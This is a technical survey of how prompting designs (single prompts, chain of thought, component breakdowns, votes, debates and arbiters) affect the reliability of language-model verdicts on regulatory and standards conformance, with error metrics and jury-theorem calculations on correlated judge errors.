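# Large language models as judges of regulatory and standards conformance: how prompting affects the reliability of verdicts

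## What a conformance verdict is and how its reliability is measured

Conformity assessment is standards bodies' term for deciding whether a product, document or record meets the requirements in a regulation, technical standard or engineering specification. *Overview of Conformance Testing* (1999), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the international definition of conformity as the fulfilment of specified requirements by a product, process or service. Organisations now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, for part of this work. According to *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), compliance systems built on such models are already in production and make determinations with legal consequences.

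A conformance verdict is a language model's answer when it judges whether an item (a design, a policy, a program, a record) meets a requirement. The model, called the judge, receives the item and a reference text, the passage of the regulation, standard or higher-level specification that states the requirement. It answers that the item conforms, that it violates the requirement, or that the material does not settle the matter. Human testers have long had the third option too. The glossary in *Testing, Interoperability and Technical Quality*, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists the test verdicts "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". Other schemes have only two verdicts. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) has assessors choose between "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", and the second also covers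 cases where the assessor could not get enough information, so missing evidence counts against the item. A judge that must answer yes or no has to guess when the material does not settle the matter.

### Three examples

The first example comes from software for the X-38, a crew return vehicle that NASA developed for the International Space Station. A high-level specification requires the onboard computers to start without synchronisation errors when power reaches them up to 2.5 seconds apart. The item to be judged is a lower-level software requirement that repeats the 2.5 seconds. In *Leveraging Graph-RAG and Prompt Engineering to Enhance LLM-Based Automated Requirement Traceability*, Masoudifard, Mowlavi Sorond and colleagues (2024) created violations in this document by removing or replacing critical words, and one query they print has 3.5 seconds in place of 2.5. The figures clearly differ,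 but an engineer could defend the altered requirement as stricter than necessary, since a system that tolerates a gap of 3.5 seconds presumably tolerates 2.5 as well. So even here the verdict depends on whether "conforms" means that the requirement matches the specification or that meeting the requirement would satisfy it.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be representative, among other things. One of the invented technical documents in the test collection *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a traffic-safety system whose developers relied mainly on data from affluent central districts. Outlying neighbourhoods have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The developers measured the gap, partly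 corrected it and put a warning in the documentation. Three legal experts rated the probability of compliance at 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The technical standard, which Ross and Pillitteri's procedures support, covers the protection of sensitive US government information outside federal agencies. Requirement 03.01.06 restricts privileged accounts, such as an administrator's, to defined people or roles, and requires their holders to use an ordinary account for anything unrelated to security. A company policy that lets administrators use their administrator accounts to read e-mail violates this requirement. Human assessors may examine documents, interview staff and test the mechanisms, but a judge that sees only the documents cannot interview or test.

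### How the task differs from choosing the better answer

"LLM-as-a-judge" more often refers to judging preference than conformance. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model judges as a scalable stand-in for human preference, useful for ranking AI systems and supplying the reward signal in training. In test collections such as MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. NIST excludes such comparisons from conformity assessment, which measures a product against the criteria of a standard. The better of two designs can still violate a requirement, so evidence about preference judging applies only partly to conformance judging. The survey reports that single-pass judges favour long answers and answers that resemble their own output, but preference experiments cannot show whether a judge is also more lenient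 with long compliance documents.

### Why organisations want automation

Cost is the usual reason for using a language model as a judge. Marino and colleagues cite estimates that an assessment under the AI Act can take two and a half days, cost €7,500 per AI system and account for up to 17% of a project's total expense. The 17% comes from an April 2021 study for the European Commission. DataGuidance's *EU*, a news notice on that study, gives it as the cost of compliance relative to total AI investment, and compliance includes much more than the assessment. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which co-wrote the study, has objected to inflated readings of its numbers. In a reply to critics, CEPS (2021) put a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, but pointed out that only a firm with no such system bears the full amount. A language model that reads one document can save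 only some of this money, because it replaces a fraction of the long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators that compliance professionals described in interviews with Marino and colleagues.

### Retrieval: what the judge gets to see

Regulations and specifications are often too long to give a judge in full, so many systems first search them for relevant passages, a step called retrieval. Commonly, software splits the reference document into passages, converts each passage and the item into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and passes on the passages whose numbers are closest to the item's. Masoudifard and colleagues also tried a variant that builds a network of the articles, standards and requirements in the text and follows the links between them. In both methods, the operator sets a similarity threshold, and passages below it never reach the judge.

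In the X-38 example, Masoudifard and colleagues list five passages that the search should have found for the start-up requirement, with similarity scores from 0.70 to 0.95. The top-scoring passage requires the computers to synchronise "in the presence of this skew" but gives no number. The passage with the 2.5-second limit scores 0.92. At a threshold of 0.93, the judge would receive the first passage but not the second, and could not tell that 3.5 seconds is wrong. Masoudifard and colleagues settled on 0.7 because higher thresholds lost too much relevant text and lower ones let in too much irrelevant text. An error in the final verdict may thus come from the search rather than the judge, and a study that gives the judge the right passage will report better results than the same judge would achieve when relying on a search.

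### Counting the errors

The measures in this field all come from a table that compares the judge's verdicts with an answer key. The counts below are from Masoudifard and colleagues for the X-38 documents, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge. "Irrelevant" means that the reference document contains nothing that bears on the item, so it is the closest equivalent to "cannot be determined".

| Answer key | Judge: conforms | Judge: violates | Judge: irrelevant | Total |
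|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforms | 334 | 11 | 1 | 346 |
| Violates | 1 | 51 | 2 | 54 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 336 | 62 | 22 | 420 |

A missed violation is a verdict of "conforms" on an item that violates the requirement. A false alarm is a verdict of "violates" on an item that conforms. There are 11 false alarms and one missed violation.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, here 51 of 62 (82.3%). Recall is the share of violations that the judge flagged, here 51 of 54 (94.4%). The two violations that the judge set aside as irrelevant also lower recall, although they are not strictly missed violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum), here 87.9%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

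Precision also depends on how common violations are. They make up 13% of the items in this table because the researchers planted them. Suppose the same judge read 10,000 documents, 100 of which violate. With the same error rates, it would flag about 94 of those 100 and about 315 of the 9,900 that conform, so precision would fall from 82% to 23%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the key, is 404 of 420, or 96.2%. That sounds better than it is. A judge that answered "conforms" every time would score 82.4% and find nothing. Kappa corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the standard formula:

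κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.962. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall proportions of each label but assigned the labels at random. The judge labelled 80.0% of cases "conforms", and the key has that label for 82.4%, so they would agree on it by chance in 65.9% of cases. The other two labels add 2.1 percentage points, for a Pₑ of 0.681. Kappa is then 0.281 / 0.319, or 0.88. The judge that always answers "conforms" has a kappa of exactly 0. For scores on a scale, such as the 1 to 5 of *AIReg-Bench*, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

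Kappa can also mislead when nearly all items belong to one class. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked whether each step of a legal test occurred in analyses written by a model. The students agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa was 0.14. Almost every step did occur, so they would have agreed about 96% of the time by chance, and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. When raw agreement is high, a low kappa may reflect the mix of items in the sample more than the reliability of the raters.

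Studies also differ in which class they call "positive", so their scores may not be directly comparable. Masoudifard and colleagues count violations as positive. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked models whether programs meet their written requirements and counted correct programs as positive, so their "false negative" is a false alarm and their "false positive" is a missed violation. The F1 in *AIReg-Bench* also uses compliance as the positive class. This choice can change the reported score substantially. With "conforms" as the positive class, the same 420 verdicts in the table above give a precision of 99.4%, a recall of 96.5% and an F1 of 97.9%, which is ten points higher than the F1 with violations as the positive class.

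### Accuracy, agreement and consistency

Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer that can be established without asking for opinions, for example because the researchers planted the error or the program fails when it runs. Such answer keys are better than opinion, but they can be wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reran Jin and Chen's study with six newer models and found that the released checking code for one set of programs defined its tests but never ran them. Later checks exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed Farrag's first audit of the labels. Under one prompt, the models raised false alarms on 20.3% of the "correct" programs by the original scoring, and on 5.9% once Farrag had restricted the set to audited programs and corrected the labels. Part of the drop arises because the original set counted some programs many times,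 but many of the models' apparent errors were errors in the key.

A correct verdict also does not prove that the judge applied the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* proposes testing this directly by deleting the rule, swapping it for one from another field or negating its obligations, then checking whether the verdict on the same document changes. If the verdict stays the same, the judge relied on surface features of the case or on patterns learned in training. Marino and colleagues ran a mild version of this test when they withheld the text of the AI Act from GPT-4o, whose weighted kappa with the experts fell only from 0.775 to 0.654.

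Many requirements have no answer key of this kind. UK financial rules demand that promotions be "fair, clear, and not misleading", and, as *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (2026) points out, a promotion can carry every required disclaimer and still mislead. For such requirements, researchers measure agreement with experts instead, and the result depends on whom they ask and how they combine the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) studied summary scoring, a task far from compliance, and found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts but at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers who had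 rated the same texts.

Consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict when it assesses the same item against the same requirement again. It is the easiest of the three to measure, since it needs neither an answer key nor experts, but it is also easy to mistake for the other two. The judge that always answers "conforms" is perfectly consistent, yet it misses all 54 violations in the X-38 items. A more realistic judge might misread one clause the same way on every run, so repeating the runs would not reveal the mistake.

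Inconsistent verdicts are more informative about a judge's accuracy than consistent ones, which place no limit on it. If two runs give opposite verdicts on an item, one of them must be wrong. A judge that switches between "conforms" and "violates" on 10% of items from one run to the next can therefore average at most 95% accuracy over the two runs, whatever the right answers are.

Different models can also agree with one another without matching human ratings. Raina and colleagues asked three 2026 models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) to rate how thorough the legal analyses were. On a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the law students, yet no model's ratings correlated with the students' average above 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models share their own rating pattern and that "reliability is not validity".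 The students' scores clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers both their measured agreement and any correlation with their average, so the true gap between the models and the students may be narrower than measured.

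## How the prompts are built, from one question to several agents and an arbiter

Every prompt design for conformance judging starts with two texts, the item and the reference text, and ends in a verdict. The designs differ in what the model writes before the verdict, how many times software calls the model, and what text each call includes. In each call, the software sends a text and the model returns another. The model has no memory of earlier calls, so it can use their results only if the software includes them in the text it sends.

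| Design | Model calls per verdict, without retrieval | How the verdict comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1 | The model states it at once |
| Free chain of thought | 1 | The model reasons in writing, then states it |
| Component breakdown | about 3 | The model splits both texts into parts, compares the parts and concludes |
| Sampling vote | one per sample | Software counts one model's answers to the same prompt |
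| Panel with majority vote | one per judge | Software counts the answers of different judges |
| Deliberation | one per judge per round | Judges read one another's reasoning and answer again |
| Agents under an arbiter | one per agent, plus one | A final model reads the agents' analyses and decides |

The example for all seven is the X-38 start-up requirement, with its 2.5 seconds changed to 3.5. According to *X-38 V201 avionics architecture* (1999), the vehicle's electronics had to tolerate at least one fault. Spare processors help with that only if they run in step, so the requirement limits power-on skew, the gap between the times when power reaches them. The exact wording matters below. The altered requirement has "a power on skew of 3.5 seconds", and the reference text has "a maximum 2.5-second power-on skew".

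### A single call

Masoudifard and colleagues print a typical direct prompt, which contains the requirement, the reference text, and instructions to check whether the reference text fully addresses the requirement and then look for inconsistencies or violations. The model answers "Conforms" or "Violates" and adds a short explanation. On the X-38 item, the researchers' expected answer is "Violates", because one text gives 3.5 and the other 2.5. A model that misses this difference might answer "Conforms", since the texts are otherwise similar.

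The direct prompt's output format puts the verdict before the explanation. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so the explanation cannot change the verdict and may only justify a guess. However, many recent models write hidden reasoning before any visible answer, and with those models a direct prompt works more like a chain-of-thought prompt.

Other direct prompts require more than a one-word answer. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), which covers Canadian and Quebec law, has the model return a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, and a score of 0.80 or lower triggers a correction procedure. The model may also answer that the information is insufficient, an option missing from the X-38 prompt. However, the software stores that answer as the same empty value it uses for unreadable replies, so the stored score alone does not distinguish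 missing evidence from a formatting error. In *CXBench* (2026), a test collection for customer-service agents, the judge works through a checklist and returns a pass or fail for each rule, with a severity and a pointer to the evidence. Any failure, even a minor one, fails the whole item.

A chain-of-thought prompt makes the model write its reasoning before its answer. In the notation of *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a model given a direct prompt draws its answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input. With a chain of thought, it first writes intermediate steps z₁ to zₙ and then draws the answer from p(y | x, z₁, …, zₙ). The simplest version adds one sentence to the prompt. Hulbert (2023), in *Using Tree-of-Thought Prompting to boost ChatGPT's reasoning*, used "Think carefully and logically, explaining your answer."

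The hypothesis behind this design is that models make mistakes when they must take several steps at once, and that writing down each step helps them with the next. For the X-38 item, the model might write down both figures before it decides. It might instead write three sentences about synchronisation and never mention the figures, because a free chain-of-thought prompt does not specify what to examine.

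A model's answer can also contradict its written reasoning. Hulbert gave ChatGPT 3.5 a puzzle in which Bob puts a ball in a cup, turns the cup upside down in the bedroom and then takes it to the garden. The model wrote that the ball would have fallen out when Bob turned the cup over, but still concluded that the ball was in the garden. This is one anecdote about an old model, but an auditor who reads an LLM judge's reasoning should not assume that the verdict follows from it.

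### The component breakdown

Masoudifard and colleagues call their second design "Chain of Thought" too, but it prescribes what the model must write. The model splits both the requirement and the reference text into purpose, required action, and conditions or constraints. It then compares each part with its counterpart and describes the pair as aligned, partially aligned or conflicting. Finally, it combines the three comparisons into a verdict with a rationale.

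The paper's appendix includes prompts for the split and the comparison, but none for the verdict of "Conforms" or "Violates". That step appears only in the paper's description of the method, so anyone repeating the experiment has to write the prompt for it. Another prompt in the appendix only lists the extracted parts and contains no instruction, so it probably belongs in the same call as the comparison prompt that follows it. With the verdict prompt added, a full run takes about three calls.

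A correct breakdown of the X-38 item would look roughly like this:

| Part | Altered requirement | Reference text | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Start the flight processors in step | Start the system without synchronisation errors | Aligned |
| Action | Synchronise the processors during initialisation | Complete power-up and initialisation | Aligned, or partially |
| Conditions | Power-on skew of 3.5 seconds | Power-on skew of at most 2.5 seconds | Different figures |

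The changed figure now has its own row, whereas in the original sentence it was one detail among many that matched. The design is based on the hypothesis that judges overlook such details unless they have to write them side by side. If so, the breakdown should raise recall most for violations confined to a single condition, as many planted errors are, and less for violations where the item omits something.

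The design can also fail in new ways. If the later calls receive only the extracted parts, they cannot recover any detail that the split drops. For example, if a model summarises the condition as "in the presence of a power-on skew", it removes the only evidence of the change, and the comparison will then find three aligned rows.

In the action row, the reference text covers all of power-up but the requirement covers only synchronisation, so a strict judge could call the actions partially aligned. The prompts have no rule for turning partial alignment into one of the two verdicts, so two judges could write the same analysis and still disagree if one treats any gap as a violation and the other only an outright conflict. The all-or-nothing rule in *CXBench* removes that ambiguity, but it may also turn trivial gaps into false alarms.

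Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, take the idea further for privacy and data protection rules. Their system translates a regulation into checklists and decision trees that a computer can execute. It then expands each checklist item into factual questions about the case and counterfactual questions about what would follow if something were different. For the X-38 item, a factual question could be "What skew does the requirement mention?" and a counterfactual one could be "Would a system that meets the requirement still start correctly if power arrived 2.5 seconds apart?"

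### When a different number is not a violation

That counterfactual question matters because the breakdown finds the changed constraint without settling whether the change is a violation. The defence of the altered requirement as merely stricter than necessary rests on one implication, where s is the skew in seconds:

correct start for all s ≤ 3.5 ⟹ correct start for all s ≤ 2.5

If the original requirement, with a skew of 2.5 seconds, conforms to the reference text, so does the altered version, with 3.5. The original conforms only if "a skew of" means "any skew up to", and on that reading the altered version also covers a skew of 2.5 seconds. Read literally, both would fail, because the original would not cover a skew of one second and the altered version would not cover 2.5.

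If the figure were changed to 1.5 seconds instead, a system could meet the requirement and still fail at a skew of two seconds, which the reference text covers. A judge that checks whether the figures are equal would flag both 1.5 and 3.5, while a judge that checks whether meeting the requirement guarantees meeting the reference text would flag only 1.5. A judge also can't rely on a simple rule such as "larger is safe", because if the reference text capped a response time at 2.5 seconds, 3.5 would violate it and 1.5 would conform.

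The altered requirement is still worth flagging. Engineers who trace requirements to their source want the figures to match, since an unexplained difference may be a typing error. Waiting longer for a late processor could also use up time that another requirement needs. These concerns justify asking an engineer about the figure, but they don't show that the start-up rule is broken.

The prompts that Masoudifard and colleagues print do not define "conforms". Their answer key counts planted changes as violations, so a judge that reasoned correctly about tolerances could be marked as having missed a violation. One sentence in the prompt defining the term would fix this. Without it, several judges may disagree because they are using different definitions, and a vote among them would decide the definition by majority.

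### Counting votes

For a sampling vote, software sends the same chain-of-thought prompt to one model several times and takes the most common verdict. Each run is separate, and the reasoning varies because the model chooses its words partly at random. Yao and colleagues point out that the method works only when the number of possible answers is limited, as it is with "Conforms" and "Violates". If four of five runs notice the changed figure in the X-38 item and one misses it, the vote discards the verdict from the run that missed it.

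This design can be expected to correct only random errors. If the model misreads "maximum" in most of its runs, the majority verdict will reflect that misreading. If the operator sets the randomness to zero, the runs are nearly identical and the extra calls add almost nothing.

A panel replaces the repeated runs with different judges, in the hope that they won't all make the same mistakes. *AUTOLAW* (Nguyen, Pham and Sun, 2025) combines seven models with three roles (judge, lawyer and prosecutor) to get 21 possible jurors. Before judging any cases, the system generates scenarios that break particular regulations, and another model scores each juror's answers to them. For a new case, the system finds the most similar generated scenario, picks the jurors that scored best on it, and gives them that scenario as an example. The verdict is a violation if more than half of these jurors give that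 answer. Since the generated scenarios are all violations, this selection may favour jurors that find violations even where there are none.

The last stage, which Nguyen and colleagues call "deliberation", is a majority vote in which the jurors never read one another's answers. In their example, a passenger eats a sandwich on a Singapore train because of a medical condition. Two jurors vote that this is a violation and one votes that it is not. The rule may well have no medical exception, but if it does, the dissenting juror was right and the vote did not take its reason into account. The same could happen on the X-38 item if two judges compare the figures and a third works out that 3.5 covers 2.5. How much a vote helps depends on how often the judges are wrong on the same items, which probability theory can make precise.

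### Exchanging reasons

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts a system as an agentic judge only if at least one of its steps obtains evidence, verifies a particular point or reconsiders a judgment in the light of another finding. Deliberation meets this test. A sampling vote or a plain majority vote only replicates an overall score, so it does not qualify, however many agents the designers say the system has.

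Rahman, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *AICCE*, built such a system to check network packets against IPv6, the standard for internet addressing and traffic. Several agents receive the packet and the retrieved clauses and decide in parallel. The software starts a debate only if they disagree or are uncertain. In the debate, the agents reconsider the evidence and can revise their decisions. Easy cases take one call per agent, and each round of debate adds another.

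The hypothesis is that a judge will recognise something it missed when another judge points it out. On the X-38 item, one agent's argument about tolerances could change two others' verdicts. But a judge that was right may also switch to the wrong verdict when a confident majority disagrees with it.

An arbiter reaches a verdict by weighing the agents' views instead of counting them. In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025), separate prompts produce the views of a lawyer, a police officer and a member of the public, and a "chief justice" then turns them into a decision. *MASLegalBench* (2025), which tests legal reasoning about the EU's data protection law, has a final model read the agents' outputs and identify the most convincing conclusion. Unlike a majority vote, an arbiter can side with a single dissenting agent that has the better reasons. However,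 the verdict again depends on one model, and the most convincing analysis may be wrong.

The most elaborate design from Masoudifard and colleagues puts three agents and an arbiter on top of the component breakdown:

1. Agents A, B and C each split the requirement and the reference text into purpose, action and conditions. The arbiter merges the best elements into one breakdown.
2. The agents compare the parts in that breakdown, and the arbiter merges their comparisons into one analysis.
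3. The agents each answer "Conforms" or "Violates" on the basis of that analysis. The arbiter adopts one agent's answer or combines them.

For the X-38 item, the opening round could repair the main weakness of the plain breakdown. If two agents drop the figure of 3.5 seconds and one keeps it, the arbiter can restore it. The closing round is more fragile because its prompt contains only the merged analysis, not the original texts. If an agent notes during the comparison that 3.5 covers 2.5 and the arbiter omits this, the later agents would have to work it out again from what remains in the analysis.

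The paper calls this design "Tree of Thought", but it has little in common with the method of that name. Yao and colleagues' method is a search program that uses the model both to propose next steps and to rate the partial solutions. The program keeps the most promising ones and, in one version, returns to an earlier step when a path fails. In a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four given numbers, it kept five partial solutions at each step. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way and 4% with an ordinary chain of thought. That result is not evidence that the three-agent design works, because the three-agent design merges its candidates at every step and never goes back.

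### Whether role-played agents are independent

In their appendix, Masoudifard and colleagues begin each prompt with "You are a set of three reasoning agents" and tell the model to write the parts of Agent A, Agent B, Agent C and the arbiter, in that order. A single reply therefore contains all four parts, although they describe the method as using "three independent agents" who work "without cross-influence". The whole procedure takes three calls, whereas separate agents and arbiters would take twelve.

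The prompt that asks for the split does tell the agents not to alter their reasoning in response to one another. But the model has Agent A's analysis in front of it while it writes Agent B's. *SPASM* (2026), a paper on generating dialogues, states the general point formally: when a model writes a whole dialogue in one go, the probability of each turn depends on all the earlier turns. For three agents and an input x, that gives

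P(A, B, C | x) = P(A | x) · P(B | x, A) · P(C | x, A, B)

whereas three separate calls give

P(A, B, C | x) = P(A | x) · P(B | x) · P(C | x)

This dependence can make Agent B repeat Agent A's mistake, or it can lead the model to give B a different opinion for variety. Yao and colleagues ask for several proposals in one context when they want to avoid duplicates. Either way, agreement among three role-played agents that the X-38 item is a violation is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate calls.

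A single-prompt panel was already in circulation in May 2023. Hulbert noted that the published tree methods needed software to make many calls, so he tried a single prompt that has the model imagine three experts who share each step of their thinking and leave if they realise they are wrong. On the ball puzzle, ChatGPT 3.5 had the experts begin with three different rooms. One exchange later, all of them placed the ball in the cup. When one expert pointed out that it must have fallen out, the others agreed at once. The final answer was right, but the others' agreement added nothing to that expert's argument.

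An earlier verdict can sway a later one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 441 human-labelled cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. GPT-4.1 classified 219 of them with and without a wrong label from a supposed earlier attempt. The wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 cases that the model got right without the label, it switched to that label in 17. An older classifier had got the other 222 cases wrong, and showing GPT-4.1 the old label roughly halved the share that it corrected, from 21.6% to 11.3%.

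An explicit instruction to ignore the earlier label, much like the independence instruction in the three-agent prompt, removed the average loss of accuracy on the 219 cases. The same kind of warning did not help in a separate test where GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. An earlier low score lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the warning and by 0.43 without it. The effect of an earlier score also varies by model, averaging 0.71 points over 20 scoring tasks for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and almost nothing for Llama 3.1 8B. These experiments used only a label or score, whereas Agent B sees Agent A's full reasoning, which may mislead it more but may also contain a correct observation. The experiments don't show how large the effect is in the three-agent prompt, but they make it unsafe to assume that telling an agent to judge independently is enough to make it do so.

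Two studies directly compared role-play within one conversation to separate agents, with different results. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Multi-Path Collaborative Reactive and Reflection agents* (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on college physics and mathematics questions. Separate instances outperformed roles within one conversation in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about one to seven percentage points. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which mainly used GPT-4o-mini, found that one conversation could match a multi-agent workflow running on the same model at lower cost.

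The second paper proves that a single conversation can reproduce the workflow exactly if, among other conditions, each agent would have seen the same history anyway. This suggests when each result should hold. Arbiters and debaters are supposed to read what came before, so running them in one conversation loses little. Agents that are useful because they read the two texts afresh should not see one another's work, so they need separate calls.

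Separate calls to one model still share its training, and therefore many of its misreadings. Some designers try to make the agents differ through instructions. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave each agent a personality, core beliefs and an area of expertise, although all ran on the same model. The agents in the X-38 prompts differ only in their letters. Splitting them into separate calls would make their opening breakdowns independent of one another's wording, but all three would still be affected by the arbiter's errors in the later rounds. To get three verdicts on the X-38 item that are as independent as possible, an operator would have to send both original texts to three different models and keep the arbiter out until all three had answered.

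## What probability says about splitting requirements and adding judges

Three independent verdicts are more reliable together than one alone, and simple assumptions are enough to calculate by how much. Suppose that each of three judges is right on 80% of items and that their mistakes are independent. The table shows how often each outcome occurs and what verdict would result from a majority vote and from an ideal arbiter, which recognises a correct analysis whenever it sees one.

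| Judges that are right | Share of items | Majority vote | Ideal arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | right | right |
| 2 | 38.4% | right | right |
| 1 | 9.6% | wrong | right |
| 0 | 0.8% | wrong | wrong |

If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. In general, if each judge is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting can also lower accuracy. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

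### The jury theorem and its assumptions

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. According to the restatement in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), if every voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises with panel size and approaches certainty. With two possible verdicts, "better than chance" means right more than half the time. If judges are right less than half the time, adding more of them drives the majority's accuracy towards zero.

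Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a lower bound on the accuracy of N independent judges:

P(majority right) ≥ 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

This bound guarantees 95% accuracy with 17 judges that are each right 80% of the time, but it requires 600 if each is right 55% of the time. The bound is cautious, and 7 and about 270 judges are actually enough. Either way, voting takes far more judges to reach the same accuracy when each one is only slightly better than chance.

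A judge can have good overall accuracy without meeting the theorem's condition on violations. For example, a lenient judge might clear 90% of conforming items but catch only 40% of violations. If 10% of the items are violations, its accuracy is 85%. A majority vote among three independent judges of this kind raises accuracy to 91% but lowers the share of violations caught to 35.2%.

Voting over repeated runs of one model has the same problem, because the model's accuracy varies by item. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on four fifths of the items and 20% of the time on the rest, which averages 80%. A majority vote over three runs is right 81.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% if the model were 80% accurate on every item. With more runs, accuracy falls back toward 80%, because the model's most common answer is wrong on a fifth of the items.

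### Judges that make the same mistakes

In the last example, the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.56 across the whole set of items, because both runs tend to fail on the hard ones. Statisticians express the cost of such overlap as an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. The formula, which comes from survey sampling, gives the number of independent measurements whose average would vary as much as the average of n correlated ones. Three judges with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

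The effective number indicates how redundant the judges are, but it does not determine how accurate their vote is. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the majority can be right anywhere from 73.6% to 86.4% of the time. It reaches the high end when every mistake is made by one judge alone or by all three, and falls to the low end when no judge ever errs alone. Even the high end is below the 89.6% that three independent judges would reach, and the low end is below the 80% of a single judge.

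*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. That rate can't be used as ρ in the formula. Two wrong judges always agree when there are only two verdicts, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same items. In another of the paper's tests, which is closer to conformance judging, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their departures from the human ratings was about 0.65. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

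Kohli measured ρ directly for nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles choosing a conformance verdict when "cannot be determined" is an option. The average correlation was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. A chain-of-thought prompt raised the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the equivalent number of independent judges to 1.94. Better reasoning by each judge would not necessarily help a panel if it led all the judges to the same mistake.

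Part of this correlation may come from the answer key. Kohli used the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer, so judges that share a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence all count as wrong together. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, since the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same kind of task and obtained an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations had an effective number of 2.6, though the panel outperformed each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 across families, which favours choosing judges from different vendors. Kohli found a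 much smaller difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined judges from different companies.

An operator with labelled test items can choose judges by the errors they make rather than by brand. For panels of five or seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with less accurate ones that made different errors. The resulting panels were slightly more accurate than those made up of only the top scorers, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

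### What an arbiter can add

In the opening table, the ideal arbiter is right whenever at least one judge is, which is 1 − 0.2³ or 99.2% of the time. A high ceiling does not show that the judges are accurate. Ten judges that toss coins have a ceiling of 99.9%, because when there are only two possible verdicts and the judges disagree, one side must be right.

An arbiter's accuracy depends on what makes an analysis convincing to it. If it adopts the most eloquent of the three analyses, and eloquence is unrelated to correctness, its accuracy is 80%, the same as picking a judge at random and almost ten points below the vote. If wrong analyses tend to be more persuasive, it does worse than a single judge. An arbiter that leaves unanimous verdicts alone must settle 80% of the disputed items correctly to match the vote. The judges average 80% across all items, but the disputed ones are likely to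 be harder.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact account of when an arbiter or a debate beats the vote. They add up the right minority answers that it rescues and the items that it solves although no judge did, then subtract the right majorities that it spoils. With the shares from the table, this becomes

gain over the vote = 0.096R + 0.008S − 0.896D

where R is the share of outvoted right answers rescued, S the share solved when every judge was wrong, and D the share of right majorities spoiled. The arbiter has over nine times as many right majorities to spoil as right minorities to rescue. If it rescues half the minorities, spoiling a little over 5% of the majorities wipes out the gain.

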